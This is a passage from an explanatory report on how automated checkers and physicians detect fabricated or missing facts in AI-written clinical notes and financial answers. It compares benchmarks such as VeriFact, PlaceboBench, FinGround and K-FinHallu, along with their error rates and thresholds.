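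The 34% measures agreement between pairs of clinicians, so it does not mean that all three agreed on a third of these claims. When two clinicians choose one label and the third chooses another, one of the three pairs agrees, which already gives 33%. Across all the text, 3,402 claims had at least one Not Supported vote, and all three clinicians chose different labels on 478 of these. Based on these numbers, all three chose Not Supported for only about 6% of the 3,402.

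The low figure is partly a result of how the group was selected, because one careless vote can put a well-supported claim in it. But it also means that the reference label Not Supported was usually decided by a vote of two to one. A checker that agrees with the outvoted clinician is marked wrong, even when only that clinician found the relevant note.

Clinicians may also read the same notes differently. In one example from the preprint, the claim is that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse recorded that he took Ambien instead of methadone, while the doctors attributed the confusion to infection in their notes. VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported when it listed seven facts by relevance and Supported when it listed the same seven by date. Not Supported is the more defensible label, because the doctors gave a different explanation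 and the nurse's note does not give a cause.

Agreement can be much higher when the reviewer has only a short passage to read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), language models had to back each clinical claim with a word-for-word quote. Two annotators then labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 91% of the pairs, although the sample deliberately included many claims without full support. At least one annotator chose "neither" for nine pairs, and both chose it for six of those. Nine pairs are very few, and the claims differed from VeriFact's, but the result suggests that much of the clinicians' disagreement came from searching long records.

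A hospital that labels its own notes could give reviewers the relevant passages as well as the full record. The passages save time, but if they come from the checker's own search, reviewers may repeat its mistakes. Hospitals should also report the checker's sensitivity separately for fabrications that every reviewer marked, because those are clear cases, whereas missing one that only some reviewers marked may be a matter of interpretation.

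### Search, missing records and wrong records

The number of facts that VeriFact retrieved affected its performance more than any other setting. With the best settings for small claims written by a model, agreement with the reference was 70.9% with 5 facts, 77.3% with 10, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. Since nearly all these claims were supported, most of the errors with 5 facts must have been false alarms on claims whose evidence the search had missed. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. Searching the whole record instead of only the current hospital stay raised agreement from 83.6% to 88.8%.

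A hospital that cut the number of facts from 50 to 10 to save money would get lower grounding scores for the same text and need a new threshold.

It also matters whether the text is checked as whole sentences or split into smaller claims. Almost 20% of the sentences from doctor-written summaries could not be checked because they were fragments, instructions or questions, compared with only 0.4% of the smaller claims from the same text. But splitting can also introduce errors. One model-written sentence listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, and the splitter produced a claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

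VeriFact agreed with clinicians less often on doctor-written text than on model-written text. Even with the two unsupported labels merged, agreement was about 79% on doctor-written text, compared with 89% for small claims and 93% for sentences in model-written text. The doctors had talked to patients and colleagues and had read notes from other wards, none of which MIMIC-III contains. Agreement also fell partly because doctor-written summaries contain many more claims that the record does not support, so a checker gains less from labelling most claims Supported.

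Chung and colleagues expect a similar fall when a doctor edits a model's draft, for example to add something the patient said that morning. A hospital could avoid some of the resulting false alarms by checking the draft before the doctor edits it, but the edits would then go unchecked.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. Doctors sometimes copy old text from note to note, so VeriFact can retrieve an error from older notes even after someone has corrected it in a newer one. When a patient is new to a hospital, the record is nearly empty, so VeriFact labels many true claims Not Addressed. VeriFact does not check for omissions, which matters because the model-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, half that of the doctors' summaries.

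### PlaceboBench and the comparison of seven tools

Blue Guardrails, which sells a competing checker, has also tested the checks sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft on medical answers. Its benchmark, PlaceboBench, uses 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered every question from excerpts of official European Medicines Agency documents, giving 483 answers, and human annotators marked the words that the excerpts did not support. Depending on the model, 24% to 65% of answers contained a fabrication.

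Blue Guardrails then ran seven tools on the answers. The table covers the tools whose individual results the company describes and shows how often each correctly identified whether an answer contained a fabrication.

| Tool | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, an open-source tool, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| Vectara | 53.6% |

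The other three, from Microsoft, Google and the open-source project MiniCheck, fell between Vectara and Amazon. The gap between Amazon and RAGAS is one or two answers out of 483.

Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be about 45% accurate, and describes most of the tools as only slightly better. But if 45% of the answers contain a fabrication, releasing every answer would be about 55% accurate, which makes it the stronger baseline. Vectara's tool did worse than this baseline, and Amazon's beat it by only seven percentage points.

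These low figures are partly due to how Blue Guardrails chose the thresholds. Amazon, Vectara and RAGAS return a score, and Blue Guardrails used the threshold that gave each tool its highest F1 on the test answers themselves. Tuning on the test data normally makes a tool look better, but here, as with FlowX.AI's value check, aiming for F1 probably led to too many flags, which can reduce accuracy. Flagging every answer would already give an F1 of about 0.62. A threshold chosen for accuracy would have scored at least 55%, the accuracy of releasing every answer. The test therefore shows that these scores separated good answers from bad ones poorly on this material, but not how Amazon's check performs at its suggested starting threshold of 0.7.

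Four of the tools also mark the fabricated words or sentences. On this task, Microsoft, Google and MiniCheck had F1 scores of 0.22 to 0.24, and Blue Guardrails had 0.923. RAGTruth's annotators often disagreed about exactly which words to mark, so Blue Guardrails' high score suggests that its product follows much the same conventions as PlaceboBench's annotators. A tool that flags a whole sentence when the annotators marked two words could lose points even though it found the error.

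Microsoft's check could not process sources longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the 483 answers. Official drug documents are often long, and a drug information service with similar material could not use the check on about four answers in ten unless it shortened the sources.

The comparison is useful evidence that general-purpose checks can do badly on drug information. Blue Guardrails wrote the benchmark, ran the test and sells the product that scored highest, so the result is only weak evidence that the product is right 94% of the time. Someone else would have to repeat the test with new questions and annotators to confirm that figure.

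A checker's rank can depend heavily on who runs the test and what material they use. The *AI Guardrails Index*, from another vendor, Guardrails AI, puts two checkers from the company's own library at the top, including MiniCheck, which did poorly on PlaceboBench. Google's and Microsoft's checks trailed the leaders in both rankings.

### Checkers in medical studies from late 2026

Researchers who don't sell checkers have mostly used them as part of larger studies, then compared a sample of the verdicts with human judgement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the medical statements in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. It used HallOumi, an open checker with 8 billion parameters, to compare statements with the web pages cited for them. HallOumi could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements, because the rest lacked a citation or cited an unavailable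 page.

Human coders labelled 100 of the statements, and HallOumi's labels matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. The study therefore treats HallOumi's support rates as lower bounds. Blocking every statement that HallOumi labelled unsupported would let through few unsupported statements, but it would also remove many supported ones.

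False alarms were also the main weakness of the system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which uses the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines to answer questions, checks each claim and rewrites those the checker rejects. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the rejections were real fabrications. Two different checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the rejected claims had shifted a numerical limit or the range of patients covered, which a checker can judge only by reading the guideline closely.

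The system still improved the answers. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed fabrications, and after correction 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total, still contained a genuine error. Expert reviewers judged 95% of the claims that the checker accepted to be clinically correct. A false alarm in this design leads to an unnecessary rewrite, so a precision of about 50% is tolerable. The same checker would be much harder to justify in a system that withheld every answer containing a rejected claim.

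## Planted errors in clinical text: what automated judges and physicians catch

In VeriFact's test, clinicians often disagreed about which claims lacked support, which made it hard to say how many fabrications the checker had missed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors. They change one detail in a note that matches its transcript and see whether a checker or a doctor notices. Because they made the change, they know what is wrong and where. Hospitals also don't have to label thousands of sentences to find enough naturally occurring fabrications.

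Planting errors is even more useful for studying omissions, because to find an omission in an ordinary note, a reviewer needs a complete list of what the note should contain, and such lists rarely exist.

### Removing a fact from a note

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges notice omissions. It uses 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has something added or altered in the other 202. The consultations are simulated or scripted and involve no real patients. The researchers work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools.

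Clinicians had already written notes for most of these consultations, but an automated audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 notes. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common type. The audit was stricter than a clinic would be, since a concise note can reasonably leave things out. Because the existing notes were not clean enough to use, Fox and colleagues made their own in three steps.

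1. A language model lists the facts in the transcript, with a supporting quote for each, without seeing any note. Other models check the list and grade facts as critical, supporting or peripheral.
2. Models repair the clinician's note until it matches the list.
3. A model deletes one fact from a copy of the repaired note. Models from different companies then check that the fact is gone and that the note still reads naturally.

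In the last step, removing every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed. The others failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the edit left the note reading oddly. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clean notes.

The final test used 293 of the omissions, all 202 additions and alterations, and 112 clean notes. Of the omissions, 150 left no trace of the fact, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, an allergy might be missing from the patient's history but still appear in the treatment plan.

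### Judges notice additions but not omissions

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same OpenAI model. The designs covered every combination of three choices: whether the prompt covers only support or also missing information, whether the judge answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. They did not let the model reason before answering because they wanted to match the budgets of real products.

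When the planted error added or altered content, the judge designs scored the flawed note below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Because ties count as half, even these figures overstate how often the judges scored the flawed note lower. One design that reached 58.5% on omissions scored the flawed note lower in only 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%.

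A hospital has no clean version of a note to compare it with, so it needs a judge that can flag the note without one. The best of the designs that give a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The AUROC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight designs, so no threshold would have made any of them useful.

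Performance depends partly on the model. With one of the same prompts, a Google Gemini model flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the OpenAI model. The Gemini model could not run with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference. It was still much better at comparing pairs with added or altered content (96%) than pairs with an omission (68%).

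The gap probably arises because an omission leaves no text to check. A judge can search the transcript for an invented dose, but nothing in a note points to an allergy it leaves out, so the judge has to detect the omission without a cue. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 study in which language models compared original and edited documents. The models found insertions easily but did much worse on deletions. Marking each deletion with a placeholder recovered much of the lost performance, but a hospital cannot do this because it does not know where the omissions are.

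Rewording the prompt did little to help the judge catch omissions. Composo's own production judge was instructed that omissions are not errors, and it flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. Deleting that instruction lowered the figure to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts. An automated search for better prompts did not improve results on consultations held out from the search.

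A grounding threshold alone therefore cannot show that a note is complete, and asking the same judge to check for completeness does not reliably fix this. A hospital needs a separate check that starts from the transcript.

### Looking for each fact by name

Fox and colleagues' fix replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a yes-or-no question about each important fact. Their pipeline first lists the important facts in the transcript, without using the note. It then removes weak or duplicate entries, which leaves about 38 facts, and grades each by severity. Finally, it checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

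The second method does the same work in a single language-model call. The automated prompt search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This prompt did poorly until Fox and colleagues let the model reason. The judge then gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so they flagged every note below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
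| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both methods clearly beat the eight simpler designs, but both still miss most omissions. Their false-alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on only 3 and 7 false alarms among 112 clean notes. The 95% interval for the pipeline's rate is 0.9% to 7.6%. Fox and colleagues devised the pipeline's rule after seeing its results on some of the notes. The pipeline caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions that played no part in devising the rule, so the rule does not seem to be tailored to the notes that inspired it.

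As with fabrications, averaging the verdicts hides a single failure. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. On one part of the test, a threshold on each note's average verdict caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate. Extending the rule to facts graded "supporting" raised detection on the full test to 59.0%, but the extended rule also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

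In another experiment, Fox and colleagues found that requiring a separate verdict on each fact helped more than supplying a list. When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, its result on omission pairs rose from 57% to 63%. A simpler pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 79%. Allowing the ordinary judge to reason raised its result to 67% without a list and 70% with one. Developers who add a checklist to an existing prompt should therefore also require an answer for every item.

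Neither method reliably detects the removal of a fact that still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single call flagged 4. These omissions can still matter, because in 90% of these notes the remaining statement was under a different heading, where a doctor who checks only the allergy section, for example, would miss it.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting fabrications, because an invented dose does not reduce how many of the listed facts the note contains. Its average score correctly ranked 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 98% for the single call. A hospital using the pipeline would also need a grounding check.

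The pipeline resembles the method used to build the benchmark, which could give it an advantage. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-by-fact checker with different prompts ranked omission pairs about as well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which system had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but is one of the paper's authors. No outside clinicians have labelled the planted omissions, so the benchmark cannot show how many of them a practising doctor would consider a fault.

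### From planted errors to natural ones

The benchmark's thresholds failed on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran three of their checkers on 261 notes from a companion audit of three commercial note-writing products. A panel of language models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The table shows the share of notes that each checker flagged at its original threshold or rule.

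| | Planted omissions | Clean notes | Real notes with a verified omission | Real notes with no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The pipeline and the single call caught at least twice as many omissions, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold. The main reason is that real notes are less complete throughout, whereas a planted omission leaves one gap in an otherwise complete note. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions that the panel missed, so the rates in the last column are upper limits.

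The single call's threshold depended on clean notes scoring exactly 10. At least 90% of the benchmark's clean notes scored 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no finding did. Lowering the threshold to 8 gave a sensitivity of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, so the score is still informative. But Fox and colleagues chose that threshold using the same notes on which they measured its performance. The original threshold's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a hospital would have to set its own threshold for each product it uses.

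In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) planted errors by removing facts from consultation transcripts, so that statements about those facts in the summaries lost their support. If the patient's remark about amlodipine is removed from the transcript, the unchanged statement "she takes amlodipine" in the summary becomes a fabrication. Fabrications produced this way sound natural, and the tester controls how many there are.

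BN and colleagues also collected fabrications that arose naturally. *MedHal* (2025), which reused this collection, reports that clinical experts labelled each statement in the AI-written summaries as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error. General-purpose detectors performed poorly on clinical fabrications, and a detector's results on planted ones did not reliably predict its results on natural ones. However, the detectors that BN and colleagues built with a language model and developed using planted errors also worked on natural ones. Planted errors can therefore help developers build a detector, but it still needs to be tested on natural output.

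MEDEC is a widely used collection of clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. According to *MedHal*, medical students wrote the errors in one part of the collection. A checker has no source to compare the text with, so it has to notice that a statement is medically wrong or does not fit the rest of the text. It could not identify the invented 10 mg of amlodipine this way, because 10 mg is an ordinary dose.

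Fox and colleagues ran the best of their eight judge designs on 300 MEDEC texts. It had an AUROC of 0.811 and caught 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This supports their finding that judges are much better at detecting wrong content than missing content. MEDEC contains no omissions, so a good result on it doesn't show whether a checker can find them.

Fox and colleagues used the same texts to compare two prompts that were identical except that the longer one also asked whether the note was complete. The longer prompt looked better because it raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUROC was about 0.8 with both prompts, and at a 10% false-alarm rate the judge caught the same share of errors with each, so the longer prompt had only made it flag more often.

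Planted errors also cannot show how often each type of error occurs, because the tester chooses the mix. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fabrications and 25% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 57.5% of the errors. If 80% of the errors in a clinic's notes are omissions and the rest are fabrications, it catches only 38%. The second mix is more realistic, since three audits that Fox and colleagues cite put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. Planted tests also usually contain one error per text, while a real note can contain several that interact.

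### What physicians catch

Most systems rely on a clinician to catch what the software misses. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts each contained a serious error: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

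At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

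Unlike the LLM judges, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The study had only four errors, so this is weak evidence that people are equally good at catching both. The task also differed from checking a note, because the physicians had no source that contained the answer.

The physicians might do better or worse in practice. Each had 18 messages in a row from fictional patients, whereas a doctor who knows a patient might notice that a reply does not fit. But more than one in five drafts contained a planted error, and people tend to become less careful when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". Doctors could therefore miss a larger share of errors if a product made fewer of them.

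Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a more recent trial, which used natural errors rather than planted ones. It randomly assigned patients in a children's emergency department to conventional discharge documents or AI drafts edited by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions in the drafts but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly.

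These numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. A wrong expansion may be hard to notice because it is a real medical term in a place where the reader expects one. "PE", for instance, can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the remaining errors were probably minor. The trial took place at a single hospital.

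Physicians who edit AI drafts may also fail to restore missing information. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, the edited notes scored 4.23, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes written without AI. The physicians may have cut details to shorten the notes.

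### Sending flagged notes to a reviewer

These results can be used to estimate what a combined system would miss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At its benchmark rates, Fox and colleagues' pipeline would correctly flag 49 of them and wrongly flag 22 of the other 800. About 69% of the flags would be correct, which is enough to keep a reviewer's attention. But 151 incomplete notes would go unflagged. If doctors read those notes as they would any other draft and noticed a third of the omissions, about 100 notes would still be incomplete.

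With the rates from real notes, the pipeline would correctly flag 103 of the incomplete notes and wrongly flag up to 179 others. It would miss fewer omissions, but as few as 37% of its flags might be correct. Both calculations assume that doctors read unflagged notes as carefully as before. If the flags lead them to read those notes less carefully, some of the benefit disappears.

A doctor given only a score of 9 out of 10 has to compare the whole note with the transcript, whereas a flag that names a missing clindamycin allergy takes seconds to check. The pipeline flagged 45 of the real notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it named the omission that the panel had found. The figure of 34 is approximate because the matching relied on shared words.

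Reviewers may also disagree about whether a flag is correct. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were correct. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that sends flags to reviewers therefore needs written rules for what counts as an error, as it does when it labels a calibration set.

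The number of corrections doctors make is a poor measure of whether review works. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 users of note-writing software, and 44% of those users said they find errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. They could report only the errors they noticed. In the children's emergency department, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, yet 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that reviewers leave in.

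## Financial tests: numbers, tables and altered answers

Checking a financial answer often takes arithmetic as well as reading. Most figures in a company filing are in tables, where the meaning of a number depends on its row, its column and a note such as "in thousands". A number can therefore appear in the source and still be the wrong answer, as in Amazon's bank-charge example or when an answer gives revenue for the wrong year. Many correct statements do not appear in the filing because they have to be computed.

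### One growth rate, three checks

If a filing gives a company's revenue as $412 million this year and $380 million last year, it entails "revenue grew 8.4%" (32/380 = 8.42%), although that percentage is not in the filing. "Revenue grew 9.4%" would be a fabrication, and a reader could not detect it from the wording alone.

A text-similarity model converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the similarity score measures how close two lists are. The two growth claims differ by one digit, so they would get almost the same score. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of these models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model should place "20%" closer to the question than "5%". On average, the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared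 with 50% for guessing.

An entailment classifier would probably detect that revenue rose, but it would have to divide 32 by 380 to tell the two claims apart, and training on pairs of sentences does not teach division. If both claims get much the same score, a threshold low enough to accept the correct answer will probably accept the fabrication too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *FinGround* that general-purpose entailment classifiers fail on ratios and margins even when they have the right passage.

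A recomputation check identifies the claim as a growth rate, finds the two revenue figures, applies the formula and gets 8.42%, so the first claim passes and the second fails. VeriFin, the system that Hall and colleagues built for tagged filings, also reports which filed values conflict with the claim and whether the claim is too high or too low, so the language model has a specific error to correct.

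Recomputation still depends on choosing the right formula and inputs. Dividing the increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's gives 7.8%. If the company later restates last year's revenue as $385 million, the correct growth rate becomes 7.0%. *FinVerify* (2026), on another verification framework for financial agents, warns that an incomplete verifier can create false assurance, because "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion".

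### FinGround: a different check for each type of claim

FinGround, published in April 2026, sorts claims into six types before checking them: numerical, temporal, entity-attribute (such as who the finance chief is), comparative, regulatory and computational. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and company and looks for a matching table cell. For a computational claim, such as a gross margin, it picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the tables and recomputes the result with a tolerance of 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround then rewrites the claims that fail and cites the table cell it used.

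Guo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its F1 was 91.4% overall, ranging from 88.1% on numerical claims to 95.6% on entity-attribute claims, with computational claims at 90.2%. GPT-4o was used both to train the detector and to label the answers for the overall figure. This overlap probably made little difference, because the F1 was 90.8% on 200 examples that financial experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

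Small numerical errors were harder to catch. The detector caught only 71.4% of errors in which the wrong value was within 5% of the right one, as 8.7% growth would be in the revenue example. That test had 50 claims, so the true figure could be from about 58% to 82%. With a tolerance threshold for numbers, the detector caught 89% of these errors, but its false-positive rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. About half of its false positives came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and 31% came from restated figures, where the old and new values both appear in the documents.

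FinGround also has its own search method, so comparing it directly with another system would mix the benefit of better search with that of checking. Guo and colleagues therefore gave the other systems FinGround's search results. The table shows the effect on FinQA, a collection of questions that require calculations from company reports.

| System | Fabricated claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
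| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround in full | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Better search lowered the rate of fabricated claims by 7.3 percentage points, and checking and rewriting lowered it by another 7.7. Across three collections, FinGround's average fabrication rate was 4.1%, 78% lower than GPT-4o's with its original search. The 68% reduction between the last two rows is a fairer measure of the checking itself.

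Checking and rewriting cut fabricated claims by two-thirds but did not increase the share of correct answers (last column). About a quarter of answers were still wrong, possibly because an answer can use real figures from the filing but take them from the wrong year or line. Rewriting also introduced new errors in 4.1% of the rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues evaluated. For example, one claim gave an improvement in operating margin as 1.2 percentage points when the correct figure was 1.1.

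*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) also found that retrieval and verification each reduced errors, in software that explains money-laundering alerts. The rate of numerical inconsistencies fell from 11% to 6% when the model could retrieve evidence, and to 3% when the system also verified and repaired its explanations.

FinanceBench (2023), one of FinGround's three test collections, is the source of the much-quoted figure that GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of questions about company filings. That figure counts refusals as well as wrong answers, and the model is now three years old. In FinGround's tests, GPT-4o answered 65% of the 150 public FinanceBench questions correctly. Researchers still use those questions, including in *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), but 150 are too few to tell good systems apart.

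### Long filings and types of error

PHANTOM, a benchmark from 2025, pairs each question about US company filings with one faithful and one hallucinated answer, both written by a language model. It surrounds the relevant passage with other filing text, up to 30,000 tokens in total (very roughly 22,000 words).

In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while at least half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch every hallucination and classify at least 75% of the answers correctly, without using any filing. A detector can also score well on these pairs by relying on length.

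They also measured what share of an answer's three-word sequences appear in the source. The median was 0.338 for hallucinated answers and 0.545 for faithful ones, but the scores overlap. Faithful answers are either close quotations or loose paraphrases, and the paraphrases often score lower than the hallucinations. A threshold of 0.453 would catch three-quarters of the hallucinated answers but also reject between a quarter and a half of the faithful ones. A threshold of 0.241 would reject a larger share of the faithful answers than of the hallucinated ones.

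Chen and colleagues then had a language model write errors of nine types, with 454 attempts for each, and ran a second check to see which had worked. An LLM judge missed 5.3% of the invented regulatory claims, 6.8% of the altered numbers and 11.1% of the errors about time. It missed 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the errors written in PHANTOM's original style. The length of the source made no difference. The judge detected small edits more easily than answers that were far from the correct one.

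Altered numbers were among the easiest errors for this judge to detect, while numerical claims were the weakest type for FinGround. The two tests used different measures and different kinds of errors. A planted wrong number usually contradicts a figure in the passage, whereas FinGround's test answers contained the models' own mistakes.

The judge was far more useful than a rule that flags every answer, because its miss rates imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the answers that weren't hallucinated. Such a rule would still have had higher overall accuracy, 89% against the judge's 80.2%, because 3,654 of the 4,085 answers were hallucinated. The 3% figure is approximate because the paper's results by error type conflict. The judge's detection rate for time-related errors is 100% in one place and 88.9% in another.

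Chen and colleagues' improved detector reached 95.6%, but its prompt also includes the correct answer, which a bank would not have for a new question.

### Conversations about Korean finance

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checkers can follow a conversation, where "that loan" may refer to something three questions earlier. Researchers from the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank built 202 dialogues from Korean financial documents. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash plant errors by changing a few words, and people reviewed the results. The test set has 404 sound answers and 404 bad ones.

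Some planted errors contradict the source. They change a number, swap a financial term for a similar one (such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan"), drop a qualifier such as "only", or conflict with an earlier answer. Others add unsupported details or answer a different question. In two further types, the assistant declines to answer when the evidence is there, or answers when it is missing.

The precision and sensitivity that Cho and colleagues report are enough to calculate the false-alarm rates.

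| Checker | Bad answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o caught the same share of bad answers, but GPT-4o raised three times as many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every answer. Gemini's precision was 88% on this test, in which half the answers were bad, and would be lower where errors are rarer.

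Many false alarms involved justified refusals. When Cho and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to name the type of error, it flagged 44 sound answers and labelled 29 of them as wrongful refusals. In a separate test with four labels, it correctly labelled only 35% of the refusals justified by missing evidence. A bank that blocked answers based on these labels would often block its assistant's correct replies that it had no information.

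Measured sensitivity to planted errors also depends partly on which model planted them. GPT-5 caught 82% of the off-topic answers written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini. GPT-4o tended to drift to another topic, while Gemini picked a neighbouring fact from the same document, such as the date a rule takes effect instead of the date monitoring begins.

Planted errors were still useful for training. After training on similar dialogues from other institutions, with a short explanation for each label, an 8-billion-parameter model classified 90% of the test items correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-5. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) likewise trained a small checker on synthetic financial claims and report that it rivals GPT-4o on two outside collections.

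### The entropy-based detector and its 92%

*Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) describes ECLIPSE, a method that, according to the paper's title, "cuts hallucination rate by 92%". ECLIPSE combines two kinds of signal. The first is semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. ECLIPSE samples ten answers to the same question and groups those that state the same facts. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two groups.

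The second signal is how much the evidence changes the probability the model gives to an answer. If a filing shows revenue rising from $380 million to $412 million, including it should make "8.4%" a much more probable answer for revenue growth. If the probability barely changes, the answer probably does not come from the filing. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines seven such measurements into a probability of hallucination.

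Singha tested the ECLIPSE detector with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2022–23, on 100 financial questions, each with one sound and one altered answer. About 35% of the alterations changed a number by 10% to 50%. The rest swapped names, reversed a direction such as "increased", or invented a fact. ECLIPSE had an AUROC of 0.89. At the threshold with the best F1, it caught 93% of the altered answers and wrongly flagged about 22% of the sound ones.

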